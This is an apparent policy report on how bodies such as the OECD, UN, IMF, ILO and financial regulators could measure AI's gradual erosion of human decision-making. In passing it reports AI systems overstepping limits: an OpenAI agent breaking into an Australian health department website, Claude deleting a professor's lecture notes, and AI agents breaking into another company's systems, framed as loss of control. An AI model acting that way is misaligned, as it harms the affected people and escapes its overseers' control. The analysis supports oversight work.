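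OpenAI's models therefore determine whether news about OpenAI counts as an incident. AIM prints a model's reasoning under each entry, so readers can look for favouritism in the published entries, but they cannot check the discarded events in the same way. Some published entries are unflattering to OpenAI, including one about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website.

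The total has grown quickly, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and earlier versions of the same page.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and hazards listed | Average increase per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | 14,783 | |
| September 15 | 17,629 | 22 |
| November 12 | 18,935 | 23 |
| December 6 | 19,660 | 30 |

These increases are not exact counts of new events, because the OECD is also reclassifying entries from before November 2024. The OECD's description of its method gives two different daily averages, about 10 and about 30. For incidents alone, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, gives a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

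### Why the count rises

Reported incidents can rise without a rise in harm, because journalists write far more about AI than they used to. TIME attributes part of the rise in a similar count, the AI Incident Database, to increased media coverage. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share is not much better as a measure of harm. More news about product launches would lower it even if just as many people were hurt. A true rate would divide incidents by how much people use AI, or by how many decisions AI systems make.

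A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which does not depend on journalists, gives a more mixed picture. It asked business leaders about AI incidents, using the OECD's definition. The share of organisations reporting any incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's annual total rose from 233 to 362. But affected organisations reported more incidents each, with the share reporting three to five rising from 30% to 50%.

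Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of coverage, some are shrinking, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink because the problem has eased or because editors have lost interest, and a count of articles cannot show which.

AIM searches in many languages, so it has a wider reach than the AI Incident Database, whose human editors rely more on English-language media. An editor's choices can also create a cluster of reports from one place. The AI Incident Database (2026) explains in its mid-2026 roundup that it has many reports from Kosovo because its editor noticed manipulated media around an election there and searched the local press for more. AIM avoids that problem, but it still depends on what news outlets in each country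 can find out and are free to print.

Duplicates inflate the total. On December 4, AIM twice listed Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 as a hazard arising from fears that AI could break the currency's encryption. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are also likely to become a separate entry, so a scandal that unfolds over months could be counted several times.

Hazard entries are especially easy to generate because a model may classify a warning as a hazard. Entries from early December include speeches by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and by an investor in Anthropic. In September, an agreement between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development added two overlapping entries to the OECD's list of hazards, even though it was meant to reduce the danger.

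The OECD is fairly open about these limits. In May it described AIM as a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", but by September it was calling AIM a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate. Comparisons of data from before and after November 2024 also need caution because the method changed then. The earlier method relied on older machine-learning techniques and, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, scored how negative the first five sentences of each article sounded.

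### An office without caseworkers

Suppose a city's housing office has 40 caseworkers who decide claims for help with rent. Over two years the office hands every decision to an AI system and moves the caseworkers to other departments. The system pays the right amounts and pays them sooner. Nobody loses a job, complains or sues.

If no newspaper covers the change, Event Registry has no event to pass on. If the local paper praises the faster payments, the story may reach AIM as one of the day's 1,000 AI events, but the models should discard it as unrelated because it describes none of the four kinds of harm. In either case, the count does not change, even though the officials who used to decide every claim no longer decide any.

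AIM does pick up similar changes when something else, such as layoffs, an objection or an accident, makes them news. The housing office case has none of these. In November the OECD counted 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to automated reviews of disability decisions as a hazard. It also counted as an incident Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, although he got them back.

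The definition might cover cases that the method misses. It includes a "series of events" and harm to "communities", and someone could argue that residents are harmed when no official they can reach decides their claims. But AIM looks for separate news events over a few days, so it cannot add up two years of small changes. In September it listed a scientific study as a hazard. The study warned that people might come to depend on language models and lose autonomy, so a warning about lost influence can raise the count even though the loss itself does not.

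### A common form for incidents

To rely less on newspapers, the OECD is preparing to accept reports from the public, and it hopes to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the form these reports would follow. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29.

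Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Two of the questions concern human influence. People can choose overreliance as one answer to how the system was involved. An optional question asks how far the system could act alone, from merely supporting a person to acting with the human "out of the loop".

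Governments can adopt the form for their own reporting rules, and Perset and colleagues invite them to make more questions mandatory. Making the question about autonomy mandatory would add little work and would show whether people were absent from a growing share of incidents. The figures would still cover only systems involved in a harm or a near miss, so the housing office would have no reason to fill in the form.

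### What AI can do, and what people let it do

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, compare AI with human abilities instead of counting harm. They rate AI in nine domains on a five-level scale, from problems that computers solved long ago to performance matching the full range of human ability. For systems available in late 2024, the OECD put four domains at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and five at level 2 (social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence).

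Those ratings have quickly become outdated, and a scale with five broad steps can miss a year of rapid progress within one step. The indicators would still be useful alongside a measure of human influence. If software took over rent decisions as soon as its language and problem-solving skills reached a certain level, capability would be a good early warning. If offices with the same software differed widely in how much they let it decide, their rules and staffing would matter more. The indicators alone cannot show which is the case, because they rate what AI systems can do, not what people have authorised them to do.

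### Companies' reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the accompanying *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which contains questions based on the code's 11 actions, such as how a company assesses risks and reports incidents.

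By November 30, 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, as did several large Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Google took part in the first round, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a copy of an OECD press release. Much smaller organisations also reported, including a preparatory school in South Korea. The French developer Mistral pledged in May to report but was not on the list by the end of November, and neither was any Chinese company. Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

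The second version of the framework is more promising for monitoring human influence than the first. The OECD (2026) launched it in May, with separate questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that use them. The organisations that use AI matter most, because they decide whether an employee approves the system's output. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, has already reported. Researchers could compare how such organisations describe human approval. Because the OECD invites annual updates, they could also check whether the descriptions weaken from year to year.

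These reports are companies' own accounts, and the OECD does not review or verify them before publication. A company can describe its oversight policy at length without disclosing how often anyone overrules the system. Adding a few questions that require numbers, such as the share of decisions that take effect before a person sees them, would make the reports easier to compare. Some organisations might then stop reporting, and the OECD could not prevent that.

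### What the OECD can make governments do

The OECD's influence comes largely from standards and comparison. Stanford HAI and McKinsey voluntarily chose its definition of an incident. The OECD has also drawn up principles for fiscal councils, so there is precedent for it to set standards for a new kind of monitor. In its peer reviews, governments examine one another's policies and publish recommendations, and a bad comparison can embarrass a government into acting. When the OECD's first international school tests put German pupils below average in 2001, the shock led to years of reform.

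Those tests worked because governments agreed to run the same exam and pay for it. An equivalent measure of human influence would need national statistical offices to add the same questions to their surveys of AI use. The OECD is well placed to write those questions and persuade several countries to try them. Its members agreed in its founding convention to supply the information it needs, but it cannot fine a government that fails to, and it has no right to see a company's decision logs.

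Members can also keep an awkward subject off the agenda, because the governments that would look worst in a comparison help set the work programme, and a new series would need their money. Once governments had agreed to a series, one that stopped reporting would at least be noticed, because the others would continue to publish.

Membership is another limit. The partnership includes non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore, but not China, and Senegal is its only African member. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has a wider reach. A few willing countries with good statistical offices would be enough for a first comparison, although those that volunteered would probably be the ones with the least to hide.

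## The UN, IMF, ILO and World Bank

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. Members include China and most African countries, which do not belong to the OECD's AI partnership. This broad membership should help the organisations compare countries, but the UN's new scientific panel on AI only reviews existing research, and the IMF, ILO and World Bank measure how ready countries are for AI or how many jobs it could affect.

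### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. Each year, the Panel must assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It therefore cannot examine how much armed forces let AI systems decide, although Moon and Boudreaux want minimum levels of human participation in the military.

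The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed to the Panel in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members. Although the Panel has no authority over anyone, the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

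Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and their findings do not need approval from UN officials. The rules on ties to companies are weaker. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution, unlike the rules of the EU's panel, does not stop them from working for an AI company. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members' backgrounds include the private sector.

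The Panel also lacks a secure budget. It relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. At its session starting in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Panel.

### Evidence without recommendations

The resolution requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". When the Panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to check new models before release. According to a UN transcript, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, replied that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

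The neutrality rule is sensible for a panel with members from both the United States and China, though the Panel has found it hard to follow strictly. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and calls a UN-based forum for governments, scientists and AI companies a "promising option". But the rule would not stop the Panel from monitoring human influence. The Panel could report, for example, that software decides twice as many benefit claims as it did two years ago, and leave governments to decide how to respond.

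The need for agreement may be a bigger obstacle. Maria Ressa, the other chair, said members wrote the report in about a month and a half and that it contains "the minimum we all agree on". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring agreement makes the report's warnings more credible, but it favours harms that researchers have already documented well. A slow loss of human influence will tend to get less space than its seriousness might justify, because the evidence for it is thin and scattered.

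### What the Panel found about human agency

The Panel's most useful finding for a monitor is that human oversight is not yet "a measurable requirement". Nobody has set concrete expectations for when people should intervene in an AI agent's work, whether they can reverse what it did, and who is accountable. The Panel also says that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggests assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement, or that software cannot yet check.

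This advice makes good use of reviewers' time, but following it could reduce human influence without anyone making a bad decision. As software learns to check more kinds of work, an office following the advice would keep withdrawing its staff from checking it.

The Panel gives more attention to another loss of control, in which some people lose power to others. Countries that depend on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A monitor should record these shifts separately from shifts of control to AI. A ministry that adopts a foreign company's model makes its country more dependent on that company, even if officials still decide every case.

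*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the Panel blurs this distinction by defining AI without mentioning the people who build it. When a company sets the threshold at which its software rejects a loan, a person has made a choice, even though no loan officer looks at the application. A monitor that ignored designers would overstate how much AI systems decide by themselves, while one that attributed every result to designers would never find any loss of human influence.

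The Panel says that research on AI and human autonomy is "still emerging" and that existing studies provide snapshots, "not the cumulative trajectory". It also acknowledges that most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. It concludes that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give those systems more access. The Panel cannot fill these gaps itself, because its job is to review existing research and it has no right to demand data from governments or companies.

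### Acting before the evidence is complete

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may be too late to act by the time they have it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further than the Panel and told governments "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He warned that governments and people will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps advancing without common rules.

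The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief in September, on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem. They also criticise the Panel's lack of openness.

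The dilemma is especially severe for gradual disempowerment, because a ten-year trend takes ten years to observe. But some responses need less proof than others. A ministry can start counting the cases its software decides, or keep some staff trained to decide them. These measures take little money and do no harm if the worry proves unfounded. Banning the software would be much more expensive and would need stronger evidence, which the counts could help to provide.

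### The dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside one hour for the Panel's findings.

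The resolution has the Dialogue's two chairs write a summary, but it does not require any government to answer the Panel. The next meeting may produce more than a summary, because its chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will contribute to a wider UN review. The Panel's first full report is due in time for that meeting, in New York in May 2027 (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page). That report is the Panel's best opportunity to get governments to discuss how to measure human oversight.

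### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers some of the same ground but originated in a request from governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, before the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report have the final say over its content.

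Its chapter on human autonomy deals with people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It covers the loss of skills, the habit of trusting AI output without checking it, and dependence on AI companions. One study it cites followed doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. It is still a good model for a monitor because it tested whether people could do the work without the system.

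The Safety Report's evidence is about individuals, and a doctor can lose a skill without the hospital losing control of its decisions. Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN Panel is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio chairs both projects and the Panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma.

### Measuring readiness and exposure

The economic organisations publish figures that a monitor could more easily update. The IMF introduced its AI Preparedness Index in a 2024 staff paper, *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. IMF staff convert existing indicators to a common scale and average them into a score between 0 and 1. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version of the ILO's index of exposure to generative AI. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* compares countries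 on four foundations for using AI. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, has a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a government completes with help from outside experts.

| Measure | Inputs | Coverage | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Digital infrastructure; skills and labour policy; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics | 174 economies | Averages for 2023: 0.68 in advanced, 0.46 in emerging and 0.32 in low-income economies | Mostly reflects general development |
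| ILO exposure index | Scores for the tasks in each occupation, combined with employment data | Global estimates | 25% of workers have some exposure, and 3.3% are in the most exposed group | An occupation gets the same score everywhere |
| World Bank AI foundations | Connectivity, computing power, data and skills | Countries compared by income group | High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produce 87% of notable AI models | Shows resources, not what organisations do with them |
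| UNESCO readiness assessment | Answers about law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology | More than 60 countries had started or finished by 2025 | A report and recommendations for each country | No common score for comparing countries |

Of the four, the UNESCO assessment has the clearest link to government action, because each government takes part and receives recommendations for its own country. Chile, the first country to complete it, later revised its national AI policy. But the assessment is voluntary, so governments that expect an awkward result can decline to take part.

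The IMF's "regulation and ethics" score reflects how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effectively its government works, not how much influence people have over AI-run systems. A country could raise its overall score by extending broadband and training engineers while its ministries handed more decisions to software. The UN Panel makes a similar criticism of the usual measures of AI capacity, which count investments, training programmes and institutions. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the Panel's follow-up brief from November: figures on computing power, models and training "tell only part of the story".

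### How the ILO scores an occupation

The ILO's measure of exposure to AI cannot show who makes decisions, because it scores only how far AI could automate each task. Gmyrek and colleagues began with Poland's classification of occupations, which describes nearly 30,000 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. A smaller group of experts reviewed the scores and discussed their disagreements. The researchers used the results to guide an AI model, which scored the tasks in the international classification of occupations from 0 (no potential for automation) to 1 (full potential).

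The international classification lists five main tasks for a credit and loans officer. The scores here are invented to show the calculation.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Interview applicants | 0.45 |
| Check applicants' finances and ability to repay | 0.65 |
| Approve or reject applications, or recommend a decision | 0.50 |
| Record payments and write to late payers | 0.70 |
| Complete loan documents | 0.70 |
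| **Average** | **0.60** |

The ILO looks at both the average and the spread of the scores. These scores are fairly high and close together, which suggests that generative AI could affect most of the job. An occupation with a lower average and one or two very high scores would go into a less exposed group, because people would still have plenty to do.

This average gives approving loans no more weight than completing documents, although approving loans matters far more for human influence. If AI became fully able to decide applications, the third score would rise from 0.50 to 1, but the occupation's average would rise only to 0.70.

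The ILO rates what AI could do in an occupation, not what an employer has let it do, so its average score for loan officers would be the same at every bank. That includes the two lenders compared earlier, although only one of them lets AI approve loans.

The share of a country's workers in occupations exposed to AI can fall even as AI takes over. Suppose 100 of a town's 400 workers have exposed occupations, a share of 25%. If software replaces 50 of them and they all find work as builders and carers, the share drops to 12.5%. An official watching only that figure might think AI had become less important to the town.

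Estimates of exposure also depend heavily on the method. The IMF's 2024 paper estimated that almost 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI, compared with the ILO's 25%, partly because the IMF considered more than generative AI. Findings on actual effects vary too, and the UN Panel cites both a study that found a relative employment decline of about 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations and Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

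The IMF paper addresses who makes decisions more directly than the ILO index does. It estimates which exposed workers AI is likely to help rather than replace, using features of their jobs such as how serious a mistake would be. Judges rank as highly exposed but well protected, because society is unlikely to let unsupervised AI decide court cases. Nobody regularly tests this assumption about human influence. If judges began to approve AI-drafted rulings without reading them closely, they would still count as protected in the IMF's estimate.

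### What these organisations could do

The IMF has the strongest existing channel to governments. Under Article IV of its founding agreement, it reviews the economy of each of its 191 members, usually every year. IMF staff visit the country, question the finance ministry and central bank, and often meet businesses and unions. They write a report for the IMF's board, and most governments let the IMF publish it. The IMF can also censure a member that supplies inaccurate data, as it did with Argentina.

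These reviews could track one part of gradual disempowerment, a state's falling dependence on its workers, using data many governments already have. IMF staff could report each year what share of national income goes to workers and what share of tax revenue comes from their wages. The UN Panel mentions one full-automation scenario in which workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero once AI can do more than about 80% of tasks. It also warns that a shift of income from labour to capital could strain governments that rely on taxing labour, a risk clearly within the IMF's remit.

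A falling wage share would not prove that people had lost influence, since trade, weak unions or rising house prices can also lower it. It would not show who decides a loan or a benefit claim either. The IMF could ask about such decisions only if it could argue that they affected economic stability. Under its founding agreement, members also need not provide data detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individual companies. The IMF could therefore review a country's banks as a group but could not demand one bank's decision logs.

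Political pressure could also narrow the reviews. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the IMF spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder, so staff have reason to be cautious about adding another subject its government might dislike. Figures on wages and taxes would be easier to defend than a new index of human influence. An unwelcome report would bind a government only if the country was borrowing from the IMF and the loan's conditions covered the same issue.

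The ILO and the World Bank are better placed to ask who makes decisions. The ILO hosts a conference of labour statisticians that sets the definitions national offices use for employment and unemployment. It usually meets every five years and last met in 2023. Through the conference, a standard question on whether workers can overrule software could spread to labour surveys around the world, though slowly. The World Bank could try out the questions on proposing, reviewing and reversing decisions much sooner than the ILO, because it already interviews managers in more than 150 economies for its Enterprise Surveys. Many of these economies have statistical offices that could not afford a new survey. The Enterprise Surveys cover registered private firms with at least five employees, so they would miss ministries and the informal businesses where much of the world works.

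## Central banks and financial stability authorities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. A bank that sold risky assets looked prudent to its supervisor, but when many banks sold the same assets at once, prices fell and they all lost money. After the crisis, governments created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in 2011. Britain gave the job to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which gained its full legal powers in 2013.

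Gradual disempowerment is similar, because each firm's decision to hand a task to software may be sensible even if the combined effect is harmful. The FPC is already concerned about this kind of problem with AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC warned in November that AI agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators could respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended.

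However, these bodies exist to prevent financial crises. If software took over every lending decision in a country and the loans performed well, the FPC would have little reason to object.

### What the FSB proposes to measure

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarises the 28 responses, which came from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys, and firms did not have to answer most of these requests. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. The authorities also used different definitions of AI. Even within one survey, some firms counted a purchased model they had modified as their own, while others counted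 it as the supplier's.

The FSB suggested several dozen indicators that authorities could use. Four of them relate to human influence, although the FSB proposed them for other reasons.

| FSB indicator | Why it matters for financial stability | What it could show about human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automated decision-making | Nobody may notice a faulty model's errors | How often people take part in decisions |
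| Autonomy of AI in trading, lending and investment | Markets may move together if nobody intervenes | Which markets people have stopped controlling directly |
| Number of firms using each popular model | Firms with the same model may make the same trades | Whether one model has a say in decisions at many firms |
| Number of critical AI services from one supplier | One failure could disrupt many firms | How many firms might have to take over decisions at once |

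The first indicator, how far firms keep a "human in the loop", comes closest to a direct measure, but the FSB did not specify how to count it. The phrase could describe both a loan officer who investigates every application and one who clicks "approve" every two seconds. The third indicator is more original. Moon and Boudreaux used a model of committees to show why a monitor should record which AI model fills each seat, and the FSB's indicator would extend that record to a whole industry.

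The FSB found little evidence so far that AI makes market prices move together, but it acknowledged that it had no direct measure of how different firms' models interact. It cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price swings changed when ChatGPT was offline. However, the trading data cannot show whether investors had been asking ChatGPT for a summary or for a decision. The AI Security Institute also used an outage to study dependence on AI companions.

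The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, so national authorities can ignore its indicators. Any monitor could still learn from one authority the FSB describes, which got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey. The authority credited the survey's simple questions, which firms with little to report could answer quickly.

### The UK survey of AI in finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents from six sectors, including banks, insurers and payment companies, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024). The regulators asked about "use cases", meaning each purpose for which a firm used AI.

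That year, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself while people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, these figures mean about 13% of all use cases were semi-autonomous. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of use cases were fully autonomous and that most models served purposes of low importance.

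Few official surveys had asked so directly who decides, but counting use cases does not show how many decisions each one covers. Suppose a bank has 50 AI use cases. In 49 of them, AI helps staff make 20,000 decisions a month in total. In the other, software approves or declines two million card payments a month with no human involvement. Only 2% of the bank's use cases are fully autonomous, but software makes 99% of the decisions. The 99% figure can also mislead, because a rejected mortgage matters far more than a declined coffee purchase. Asking about one type of decision at a time, as the business survey module would, avoids both problems.

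The regulators published the fourth round on October 26, 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI uses supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
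| The same share among highly important uses | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud services | 73% | 79% |
| Most autonomous category | 2% of AI uses | 2% of firms answering the full survey |

The two figures in the last row measure different things, so their similarity isn't evidence that nothing changed. The 2024 figure counts uses of AI, while the 2026 figure counts firms with broadly autonomous agents. Since 2% of 105 firms is two firms, one more such firm would raise the share by half. The regulators also warned against comparing the rounds directly, because the survey's respondents and scope had changed.

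The new questions divide agents by how much freedom they have. Among firms answering the full survey, 80% used agents to support people's decisions, 46% used agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% used agents that needed human approval only for certain actions; a firm could belong to several groups. These categories are a good basis for a time series, and other industries could adopt them with little change. The results would be more informative if firms also reported which actions needed approval and how often staff refused it.

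At most 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. That suggests people still make most of the sensitive decisions, but the figure excludes the older software that banks have used for decades to score loan applications and place trades. If a scoring program replaced a loan officer's final say in 2010, a survey question about agents would not capture that change.

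Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey, which was open to firms in July 2026, is voluntary. The regulators run it only about every two years, which is slow given that many firms had barely begun to use AI agents when the previous round took place.

### Data that firms must supply

The regulators choose to rely on a voluntary survey. Banks must already file regular returns on matters such as their capital and lending, and UK law lets the regulators order a licensed firm to supply information they reasonably need for their work. They could use that power to require every bank to report how many loan applications its software decides and how often staff overrule it, provided they could connect the request to their duties. This would be easy for loans, because bad lending decisions cause losses and unfair treatment.

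Trading already has a compulsory record of who makes decisions. Since January 2018, the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has required investment firms to report their transactions to supervisors in detail. When a firm makes the investment decision itself, it must identify the person or computer algorithm responsible for that decision. It must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. If both took part in the execution, the firm names the one primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance.

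Supervisors could use these reports to calculate the share of each firm's trades decided by algorithms each month. The reports have three weaknesses: many algorithms are simple rules rather than AI, each firm writes its own criteria for shared responsibility, and the reports are confidential, so the public would see only the totals that supervisors chose to release. Among the institutions covered so far, the reports are still the best precedent for measuring human influence, because firms record each decision as they make it instead of estimating once a year.

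AI agents will make such records harder to keep. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If a customer's shopping agent pays a shop's sales agent through a bank's payment agent, a single field for "the algorithm responsible" will not be enough.

Regulators also track the technology companies that financial firms depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and give it to supervisors. For services that support critical functions, a firm must also record whether it could replace the supplier or bring the work back in-house. Recording whether the work could come back in-house is close to recording whether people could take back control of it, although a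 bank might bring a service in-house by running the same software on its own computers.

EU supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms at once. They consider how many financial firms rely on each supplier, how important those firms are and how easily they could switch. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 critical providers. The supervisors can inspect these companies, demand documents from them and fine them daily if they do not cooperate.

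Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", but the Treasury decides which companies it covers. The first four were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight of them began on July 13, 2026, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added those five in November. Three regulators oversee these companies jointly: the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

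A regime like this helps when evidence about a model and evidence about its users are held in different places, a problem the EU AI Office also faces. Financial regulators can question both the bank and its supplier, so they could ask the supplier for usage logs and compare them with what the bank says about human approval. But both regimes exist to keep services running, whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

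### From "comply or explain" to an order

Most financial stability bodies do not supervise firms themselves, so they need other authorities to act on their warnings. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) includes the governors of the EU's national central banks, but it cannot issue binding orders. Instead, authorities that receive its recommendations must follow them or explain why they have not.

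In December 2021, the European Systemic Risk Board recommended that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and markets, build a system to coordinate the response to a major cyberattack.

1. The ESRB's General Board adopts it, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and sets dates for replies.
2. The recipients must report what they have done or justify doing nothing.
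3. The ESRB assesses the replies. If a recipient has not acted and its reasons are inadequate, the ESRB informs the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
4. If the recommendation is public, the Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to explain the ESRB's verdict.

The three authorities accepted, and in July 2024 they announced the new system. If they had refused, the process would have ended with embarrassment in front of the Parliament. The third step makes the arrangement more than a formality, because a recipient cannot satisfy the rule with just any excuse. The EU AI Office, by contrast, does not have to give reasons when it closes an alert from its scientific panel.

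The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) can issue recommendations to the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which must comply as soon as reasonably practicable or publicly explain why they will not. An open refusal is unlikely because the heads of both regulators sit on the FPC. Their presence probably makes its recommendations more practical, but it also means members may drop an idea the regulators dislike before the public hears of it.

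Unlike the ESRB, the FPC can also give the two regulators binding directions. Parliament has to approve each type of measure in advance, and the approved list covers matters such as how much capital banks hold and how much people can borrow against a home, but not AI.

| Instrument | Recipient | Can the recipient refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB recommendation | EU institutions, national governments and supervisors | Yes, but it must justify itself, and the ESRB judges the reasons |
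| FPC recommendation to regulators | PRA and FCA | Yes, but it must explain itself publicly |
| FPC recommendation to the Treasury | UK Treasury | Yes, with no "comply or explain" duty |
| FPC direction | PRA and FCA | No |
| EU supervisors' recommendation on technology risk | Critical technology provider | Yes, but it must give reasons within 60 days |

The comply-or-explain rule in the last row covers technology companies. If a provider refuses a recommendation and its reasons are inadequate, EU supervisors must say so publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts with the provider. A cloud company may therefore take a non-binding recommendation seriously to avoid losing customers.

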